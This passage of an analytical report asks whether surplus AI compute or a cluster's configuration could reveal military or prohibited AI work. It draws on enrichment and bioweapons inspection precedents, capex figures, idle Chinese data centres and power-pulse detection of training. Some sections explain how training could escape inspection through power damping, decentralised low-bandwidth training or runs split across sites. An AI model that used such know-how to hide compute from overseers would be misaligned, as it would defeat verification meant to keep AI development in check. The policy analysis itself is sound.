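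Governments have a practical reason to want allies tested too. In 1974 State Department officials worried that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons to dominate the region. The Shah fell five years later. If the sales had gone ahead quickly, the Islamic Republic would have inherited the reactors and perhaps a reprocessing plant.

The IAEA could not apply the test to every country under its present agreements. China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has only a voluntary safeguards agreement, so inspectors can't examine the Xiapu reactors unless China offers them. The IAEA's board also consists of governments, which bring their own suspicions to any vote on how to respond to a result.

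## Can anyone say how much AI compute a country needs?

Nobody can yet reliably estimate a country's need for AI compute to within a factor of two. Credible estimates of a reactor's need for enrichment differ by only about a sixth, because a reactor must split a certain amount of uranium-235 to generate a given amount of electricity. If enrichment became cheaper, the operator might leave less uranium-235 in the tails, but the reactor would not burn more fuel. No physical process sets the amount of AI a country uses, and people use more of it when it gets cheaper.

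### A need that grows as prices fall

In Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, a Chinese analyst estimates that the price of connecting other programs to AI models has fallen by about 90% worldwide. China's average use passed 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day by the end of March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. If Chinese prices fell by 90% over the same period, spending would still have risen about a hundredfold. This is a rough estimate because the price and usage figures may cover different dates or products.

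Better software has the same effect. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI model, Muse, took a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If its number of users stayed the same, Meta would then need far fewer chips. Yet in the same results it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

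AI companies can also nearly always use more compute, for example to run more experiments or let their models work longer on each answer. An inspector can weigh the extra uranium that spare centrifuges enrich, but experiments run on spare chips leave only files.

Growth forecasts don't settle how much AI compute a country needs. The research company IDC and Inspur, a Chinese company that sells AI servers, recently raised their forecast of annual growth in China's AI compute between 2025 and 2030 from 46.2% to 50.3%. Compounded over five years, the change adds about 15% to the 2030 total, so one revision changed the forecast by almost as much as the whole disagreement over a reactor's fuel.

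Misjudging when demand will arrive matters even more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *AI chips* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If demand grows at that rate, a planner who expects it nine months too early will build twice the capacity needed. In the earlier worked example, errors of that size made a surplus much weaker evidence of weapons intent.

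### Who has the compute

Capacity is easier to estimate than need. Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Estimates of national shares depend on what the analyst counts.

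| What the analyst counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers located there, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Compute acquired since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | not reported |
| Number of chips, whatever their speed | not reported | about 18% |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) and the second from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records. The other two rows are Epoch AI figures reported in a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share of chips is nearly twice its share of compute because it relies more on weaker chips.

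All of these figures are uncertain for China. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share had reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but could not tell whether this was real or a result of poor data. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a range wide enough to change any conclusion about a surplus.

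China's official totals differ too. Its industry ministry put capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The National Data Administration's figure for the same month was about 2,450, or 12% more. By the end of September the total was 2,592, as 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reported. That exceeds the 2,576.5 that IDC and Inspur forecast for 2026, though IDC and Inspur may count differently.

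The unit is also less reliable than the SWU, which represents the same amount of enrichment in any centrifuge. Two chips with the same peak speed can serve users at very different rates because they differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. When Epoch AI adjusted for these differences, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute.

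Finally, a country's compute is not the same as the compute its users have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists chips under the company that owns them, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute there. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply is rented in other countries. In April, before changing its model, the newsletter estimated more than a third.

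### Amazon would fail the test

After first-quarter results in 2026, the Financial Times put the year's capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion. Fitzgerald gives $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, up from about $640 billion in January. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes enough to compare spending with sales. It spent $51.1 billion on capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The ratio is

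51.1 / 46 ≈ 1.11

so AWS spent $1.11 on new capacity for every dollar its customers paid. Much of the revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing, so the ratio for AI alone is probably higher.

An inspector might use the previous year's ratio of capital spending to revenue as a guide to what is normal. For AWS, that ratio was about 0.76, and its capital spending has since risen by 102% while its revenue has risen by 39%. At the earlier ratio, its $46 billion of sales would justify about $35 billion of capital spending. AWS spent 45% more than that, though nobody thinks it is hiding a weapons programme.

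The comparison is unfair to AWS, because equipment bought in one quarter earns money for years. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. If AWS divided its money the same way and its buildings lasted 20 years, a year of spending at the third-quarter rate would add about $6.4 billion a quarter to its costs, before electricity, staff and interest. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion over the year. On these figures, AWS's spending appears to be in line with customer demand.

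Countries can fail the test in the same way. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, while China has acquired about 14% as much compute as the United States since 2022. Judged by the American ratio of compute to sales, China has roughly 40% more compute than its sales justify. This is a crude calculation because it leaves out most companies in both countries, and Chinese firms may charge less for the same work. AWS has a 45% surplus, so an analyst who still finds China's surplus suspicious would have to explain why the one at AWS is not.

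Companies also commit to spending years ahead. At the end of September Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned spending for 2026. Meta will start paying rent on data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. An observer who compared these commitments with present demand would find a large surplus, much as critics of Iran did when they left its planned reactors out of their estimates of its needs.

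### Is it a bubble?

Some investors think the largest American companies are building too much. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculated that five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The five biggest builders also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

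Google's managers acknowledged that AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large customers of the cloud companies, pay for compute partly with investors' money, so some of the demand that justified the new data centres would disappear if that funding stopped.

Recent evidence also points to a shortage. Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both reported strong cloud growth, which *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) attributed to demand for AI. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to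 reduce their AI budgets.

Both sides may be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. Customers can be short of chips in 2026 and still want fewer in 2029 than companies have ordered. Executives also know their spending plans only for the next year, while most of the new equipment has to earn money for at least six years.

American telecoms companies overestimated demand for optical fibre in the late 1990s. They laid tens of millions of miles of it, encouraged by a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's laboratories, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic grows 4-fold at that rate, but about 158-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A company that planned for the faster rate would have built nearly 40 times the capacity it needed.

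Engineers added to the surplus by finding ways to send many more signals down each strand. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the fibre stayed unused for years, until online video and cloud computing created new traffic. Companies competing for a growing market had built far more capacity than it needed, with no military purpose.

Owners of AI chips would have less time to find customers than owners of fibre. Fibre stays usable for decades, but Google expects its servers to last about six years, and newer chips may make them uneconomic sooner. If demand fell short, the owners would probably cut prices to fill their machines. The apparent surplus would then shrink, but this would not show what the chips were originally for.

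### Idle data centres in China

The best-documented surplus of AI compute is in China. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Encouraged by local governments, investors with little experience of AI had rushed into the business. Many had built data centers for training models in remote provinces, just as demand was moving towards inference, which often works better close to users.

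The problem persisted more than a year later. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese technology commentary, cites government figures of more than 500 AI computing centres in use and almost 400 more planned or under construction. A state research academy calculated that these centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. Inspur's research institute puts average use at only about 30%, although Inspur and IDC jointly forecast rapid growth in compute.

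The unused 2.4 billion chip-hours are equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. A foreign analyst might well find that number alarming, because companies train leading models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But if the idle chips were spread evenly over 500 centres, each would have about 550. Whether chips scattered like this could do anything dangerous depends on how they are connected.

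赛格大道 attributes the overbuilding to how superiors judge local officials. Superiors look at the money invested, the number of racks and the total computing speed in PFLOPS, while companies care about the price of an hour on a chip and the share of racks they can fill. Provincial officials built too many steel mills for similar reasons. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for local AI computing centre projects, and one county in Shandong planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan. In their latest five-year plans, 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities named AI as a priority.

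Large companies were short of chips at the same time. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly any chip in its cloud servers was idle. Chinese factories could make about 2.6 million AI chips a year by the commentary's estimate, against demand for more than 4.2 million, and Chinese companies were renting or building capacity in South-East Asia. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, a Shanghai executive said that there was both a surplus and a shortage because supply and demand did not match by chip model, time or region. A national total would combine Alibaba's full servers with a county's empty ones and hide both problems.

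A government could also choose a more flattering utilisation figure. China's industry ministry reported that the country's computing facilities were 71.4% utilised in mid-2026, almost twice the 36.8% for AI centres in 2025. The ministry seems to have counted all computing facilities, including ordinary servers, so both figures can be correct.

China has responded by looking for customers, as one would expect of officials who had built too much for civilian reasons. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* describes a national platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity, about 7% of China's AI total at the end of 2025. Its official purposes include government services and major scientific research. In a crisis, the platform could also direct civilian chips to military work, so it would give China some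 mobilization capacity whatever its designers intended. But the platform is weak evidence of weapons intent, since any government with idle public data centres would want to share them out.

### Chips for users elsewhere

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had been the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He concluded that demand from China had moved to them, and called the region a smuggling hub. In November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the four countries and Brazil.

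McGuire applies the surplus argument to compute, but infers smuggling instead of weapons as the hidden purpose. Epoch AI found other evidence that supports this inference. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But Malaysia's imports can also look too large for its economy because some of the chips stay in Malaysian data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. These rentals meet a real commercial need outside Malaysia, and American rules did not restrict them before November.

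The Gulf states present the same problem on a larger scale and more openly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach 5 gigawatts. The UAE has about 11 million people, so that is roughly 450 watts each. To match that per person, the United States would need about 155 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced plans for about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

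The governments never claimed that their own citizens would use all the compute. American officials said that the Abu Dhabi campus would let US cloud companies serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of it. The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, and they want something to sell besides oil. Exporting most of a plant's output is normal in enrichment too. The Netherlands has one small power reactor and a large enrichment plant that supplies customers abroad, and few people see this as evidence that the country wants nuclear weapons.

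Planned capacity is easy to mistake for existing capacity. Voronoi (2025), a site for sharing charts, ranked the Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents on only about 188,000 chips. That would make the average chip more than 120 times as powerful as an H100, and the total is larger than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world. The ranking presumably included sites that nobody had built. It closely matches *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* by TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company that added up clusters from an Epoch AI dataset.

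Many of these planned projects may never reach full size. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large planned projects outside the United States, Europe and China, but says they may be riskier than American or European ones. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. An export plan also does not settle who will control the chips later. Even if American companies run the Abu Dhabi campus now, a future government could take it over, just as Iran's revolutionary government would have inherited the Shah's reactors.

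### What a surplus estimate would need

The most useful start would be utilization data for each site and type of chip, if inspectors could get it, because a national average hides the difference between Alibaba's data centres and an empty county one. Inspectors would need the hours chips were available and the hours they ran. But owners can keep chips busy with worthless work, so high utilization is weak evidence that a country needs its compute. Low utilization is better evidence that a country has a surplus than of what the surplus is for.

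Inspectors would need customer records to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI divides the large cloud companies' use into renting to customers, training and running their own models, and improving products such as search and advertising, but says it is unsure which of these is largest. If specialists can't establish the largest use for listed American companies, foreign inspectors would have little chance without access to the companies' accounts. The American rule of November 2026 could produce some of the records. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, and it treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. Data centres inside the United States are exempt, so inspectors would know less about their customers than about those of data centres abroad.

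Customers would object to wider disclosure, as the American drug industry did when Russian inspectors visited Pfizer. An accountant could report only the share of chip-hours each type of customer bought, without names. Companies would find that easier to accept, but it would not expose a military laboratory that rented chips through an ordinary firm.

Inspectors would also need a business plan written before anyone raised suspicions. Listed American companies already publish much of what such a plan would contain, since investors want spending forecasts and purchase commitments every quarter. The four largest spenders raised their 2026 plans by about 14% between January and October, so inspectors should keep every version and ask what changed. For a Gulf campus, the plan would have to name export markets, and signed contracts should follow within a few years of opening. A campus that stayed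 half empty and never looked for tenants would be much harder to explain than one that had misjudged the market.

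## Does a cluster's configuration reveal more than its total compute?

A country's total AI compute cannot show whether it could train a frontier model, because chips scattered across hundreds of small data centres, like China's idle ones, are a poor substitute for one large cluster. A cluster's configuration (its chips, network, cooling and power supply) is better evidence. It can show that a site is capable of frontier training, and sometimes that training is under way, but almost nothing about whether the finished model is for military or commercial use.

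### What frontier training needs

Developers train a large model by giving thousands of chips different batches of data. After each step the chips pool the adjustments they have calculated, called gradients, so every copy of the model stays the same. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper about power supplies for AI racks, reports that training models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running almost in lockstep. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so one slow chip or connection delays the whole run, and the cluster needs a fast interconnect. The chips also need high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, or they would sit idle waiting for data.

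SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest AI clusters. Company figures cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* add up to at least 440,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 processors by June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these equal about 1.1 million H100s and that the site's computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip has about 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Within a standard rack of 72, each chip can send data to the others at 0.9 terabytes a second, but the network card that links a GB300 to other racks carries only about 0.1. Epoch AI's profile has no figure for the network between Colossus 2's racks, although that network largely determines whether the chips can work as a single system.

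Serving users takes far fewer chips at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips. These groups of chips exchange little besides text, so a company can put them in different cities, near its users. Their workload also rises and falls with the time of day, while a training run continues around the clock, although operators can fill quiet hours with other work. Memory bandwidth does not help distinguish inference from training, because a model writing an answer is usually limited by memory bandwidth rather than by arithmetic.

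### Buildings, cooling and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images. They look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories rarely have together. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from its fans and floor area, and calculate

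IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 45% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could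 be from 30% to 78%.

Analysts can also apply the method abroad, but they learn less about a site's future where governments publish no permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report that uses Huawei's Horinger site to examine China's compute gap. Another government might struggle to check such estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not the details of its image analysis, and that a rival firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its model privately.

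Satellite images are good evidence that a large data centre exists and fair evidence of its size. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such images can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, which also need cooling, generators and substations. The largest sites are easier to identify because few other computers use so much power in so little space. But a site could look the same from above whether it is training a model or running a chatbot service, and outsiders may not know who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

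### Power records

Monthly electricity consumption reveals little more about a cluster than its coolers do. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a site does not always run at full capacity and may divide its chips among many jobs. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has declared could look for undeclared ones by comparing expected and actual consumption. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary servers, share a building.

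Much faster power measurements can reveal what the chips are doing. In lockstep training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange data. *EasyRider* estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. This produces a regular pulse in the power supply, usually every second or two. Grid operators have already seen such pulses. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of high-speed records from Dominion, an American electricity company, contained a cycle of about 2.5 seconds, which observers first mistook for a grid stability problem.

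Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an outside inspector could use this pulse. They simulated a data centre's power draw and added the noise of a meter on its supply cable. The pulse's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so they used a sonar method that follows a drifting signal instead of searching for one fixed frequency. If the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, this method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1% of the periods when the site was serving users. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, far more often than billing requires.

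In terms of the earlier Bayesian examples, the likelihood ratio is at least 96, compared with 8 for surplus capacity even where innocent states rarely overbuild. But this ratio is for training, not for weapons intent. It also comes from simulated data in which one run used nine tenths of the AI equipment's peak power, whereas a real site such as Colossus 2, which Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share, may mix several jobs. Kimpson and colleagues note that the meter detects any regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar rhythm would set it off. An innocent site would also produce about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a pulse that persists, as it should in a run that lasts for weeks.

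A steady power supply, by contrast, is weak evidence that nobody is training a model. Large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so utilities and data-centre operators have reason to smooth them. Southern Company, another American utility, now limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at the frequencies where training pulses occur. The 28-megawatt swing in the *EasyRider* example would probably break that limit. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that damping completely removed the pulses from a large training cluster. As such limits spread, ordinary commercial training will become harder to recognise from the grid.

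### Purchases and visits

Chip purchase records show how much computing a buyer could do, but not what kind it intends, because companies use the same processors for training and inference. Orders for network equipment reveal more, since a buyer that only wants to serve text to users has little need for expensive switches and cables joining tens of thousands of chips. UNSCOM faced a similar question in Iraq, where the types of growth media were better suited to anthrax and botulinum than to hospital work. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining their suppliers' records.

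The inference from network purchases is weaker than UNSCOM's, because a company may buy a fast network so that it can train a model on the cluster one year and serve customers from it the next. Serving images or video also needs more bandwidth than serving text. An order for a fast network shows that the buyer wants to be able to train, while an order for a slow one is better evidence that it does not.

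Inspectors on site could count the chips, read their serial numbers, trace the network cables, and install cameras to detect later changes to the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes checking buildings for hidden rooms. A visit could establish with some confidence whether a site can train a large model. To find out whether it is doing so, inspectors would need to read the code or take measurements while the chips are running. Inspectors at Iraq's Al Dawrah vaccine plant had the same difficulty.

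### Checking that known chips are not training a model

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, examined how one government could verify that another's data centres were not running a training job above an agreed size. Inspectors would first locate the chips and rule out sites that could not support such a job. At the remaining sites, they would try to account for enough of the chips' time that too little remained for a forbidden run.

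This resembles a material balance, with chip-hours in place of growth media. A site with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors could confirm how it used 95% of them, the other 1.2 million would be equivalent to 500 chips running for the whole period. Real accounts would be less exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A job that its owner declares as 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

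The table gives the authors' ratings for several ways to verify what the chips are doing.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the bandwidth between small groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Compare power and network readings with those of approved work that inspectors have watched | High | Under 2 years |
| Measure how fully the chips are working | Medium | Under 1 year |
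| Repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Build chips that are inefficient at training | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Attach secure processors that monitor or restrict the chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could safely ignore sites with few chips, because 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might carry out one large training run together. They consider bandwidth restrictions relatively robust, which supports the view that configuration is better evidence than size. A group of 128 well-connected chips with little external bandwidth can answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. Inspectors could confirm the restriction by examining the cables and network equipment, without reading any code.

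"High" means only that the raters know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. All the ratings assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the raters have low confidence in most of them. A method that is easy to introduce can still fail to catch a determined state. The raters thought that readings of power or network use alone would be unreliable against such a state, so they paired them with temporary access to the code. Kimpson and colleagues' results are more encouraging about power, but they come from simulations, and the 2024 ratings were quick judgements, so neither settles how reliable power readings would be.

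### Why training is getting harder to recognise

Training has changed with the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the compute. When xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster for reinforcement learning, with more than ten times as much compute as before. Chips generating attempts can work in small groups that don't wait for each other, much as they do when serving customers. Only the updates to the model need the close coordination that produces a strong pulse. An inspector who looked only for the older pattern could miss much of the training behind companies' best models.

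Training has also begun to spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that Google had already trained Gemini in more than one data centre, using its own fast network. Nvidia now supports such training and has tested it on Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that reduce the data the sites must exchange, often by a factor of 500. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, joined by ordinary internet connections.

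Those models were small, and the startups mostly wanted to show that the approach was possible rather than to get the best performance. Google and Nvidia offer better evidence that large runs can span several sites, but over fast networks that their operators control. The methods that need little communication are a more serious problem for verification, because restricting bandwidth works only if training needs far more bandwidth than inference does. If they prove practical for the largest models, restricting bandwidth would lose much of its value as a verification method, and Scher and Thiergart considered it among the most promising. They expected this kind of progress and recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding large data centres.

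The power pulse may persist when a job is split across several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which uses measurements that grid operators routinely collect, explains that the power draw at every site then follows the same cycle. Matching cycles could therefore reveal that distant data centres are working together. The paper describes a burst of power when the chips communicate, whereas *EasyRider* and Kimpson and colleagues describe a drop. Either would produce a regular cycle, but the disagreement suggests that an inspector should learn each site's pattern before relying on it.

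Companies still have reasons to build in one place, and Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. If no single site was large enough for such a run, a commercial developer might spread it over several for that reason alone.

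### Evidence of training is not evidence of purpose

Even if inspectors established that a cluster was training a frontier model, they would not know whether its purpose was military. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to produce almost the same power and network readings as one answering questions about cybersecurity. The same should be true of training, because the chips do the same kind of arithmetic whatever the text is about.

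In some of the earlier cases, the kind of equipment or material was evidence of its purpose, as with Stepnogorsk's bomb-filling line and Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. A training cluster has no equivalent feature, since most known frontier models come from companies that sell them to the public. If 10% of large clusters had a mainly military purpose, and 60% of the military clusters and 60% of the civilian ones trained frontier models, learning that a particular cluster trained them would leave the probability of a military purpose at 10%. Training a frontier model might even be slight evidence against a military purpose, if armed forces more often adapt an existing model than train their own.

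A model's purpose can also change after training. A company could train a general model for its customers and license it to an army a year later without altering the cluster, so inspectors could not have predicted the deal by examining the hardware during training.

To learn a cluster's purpose, inspectors would need to know who pays for the work, what data the developers use and who receives the model. Scher and Thiergart favour whistleblower protection and staff interviews, because people can report what sensors cannot detect. Location may also help, just as the military base around Fordow added to suspicion of Iran. Scher and Thiergart advise against building AI data centres at sensitive military sites, mainly because that would make inspection harder. A cluster on such a site with no outside customers would deserve the same questions whether its chips were training a model or only running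 a finished one.

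## Would military or prohibited AI work need enough compute to stand out?

Most of the military AI work that analysts have documented would use too little compute to stand out in a national total. A drone can follow its target with a small, cheap chip, and a Chinese military laboratory requested only 16 advanced chips for research with two open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Training a new frontier model takes far more compute, but even a run on the scale of the largest in 2025 would use only about 1.6% of what China's chips could provide in a year.

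### Chips, days and national shares

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 3.5 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic sustained speed. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ / (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 33,000 chip-days

or 1,000 chips for about a month. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest known runs of 2025, takes 16.5 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for about 165 days.

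ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million. The United States has acquired 72% of the compute added since 2022, and if it holds the same share of the total, it has about 14 million. In a year, China's chips could supply about 1 billion chip-days and America's about 5 billion. The smaller run would use 0.003% of China's annual supply or 0.0006% of America's, and the larger run would use 1.6% or 0.3%.

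### From drone guidance to frontier training

Drone guidance needs the least compute. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets to run on cheap chips inside the drone. A researcher told GZERO Media there was no point putting an expensive chip on something "that you use once". With autonomous navigation, the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also says tasks such as locking on to a target need little processing power. Neither CSIS nor the institute gives a figure for the compute used in training.

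Analysing drone footage takes more compute. Ukraine's armed forces receive tens of terabytes of intelligence data a day, and software that recognises objects in live video has to process 30 or more frames a second. When the Ministry of Defence analyses recordings afterwards, it reserves computing power for blurred or high-altitude footage that people find hard to interpret. This suggests it could use more compute than it has, though CSIS does not say how much.

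A state can also fine-tune an existing open model, which means training it further on specialised data. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) gives the example of a general model fine-tuned to detect an adversary's missile movements. The compute needed depends on the model and the data, so no single estimate covers every case. As a rough guide, running the 16 requested H100s for a month would take 480 chip-days, or about 1.5 × 10²² operations.

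Specialised scientific models fall in between. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biological-sequence models trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Training at that threshold would take 100 chips about a month. The threshold was a regulatory choice and does not show how much compute a dangerous model would need. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 biological models in its dataset.

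Cyber operations use compute mostly to run a model. Governments don't publish how much they use, but ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100-equivalent allows a rough estimate. At that rate, 10,000 copies of a model working around the clock, each processing 50 tokens a second, would need about 2,250 H100-equivalents. If the copies kept rereading long files and processed ten times as many tokens, they would need 22,500, which is still less than 1% of China's stock.

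The table compares these amounts with a year of national compute. It includes DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model whose developer disclosed a training run of 2.788 million chip-hours. ChinaTalk multiplies that figure by 1.5 because it suspects Chinese companies understate their compute.

| Work | Chip-days | Share of China's yearly compute | Share of US yearly compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition and drone guidance | no published total | unknown | unknown |
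| 16 chips for a month, to adapt an open model | 480 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 11 million |
| Biological model at the old reporting threshold | 3,300 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
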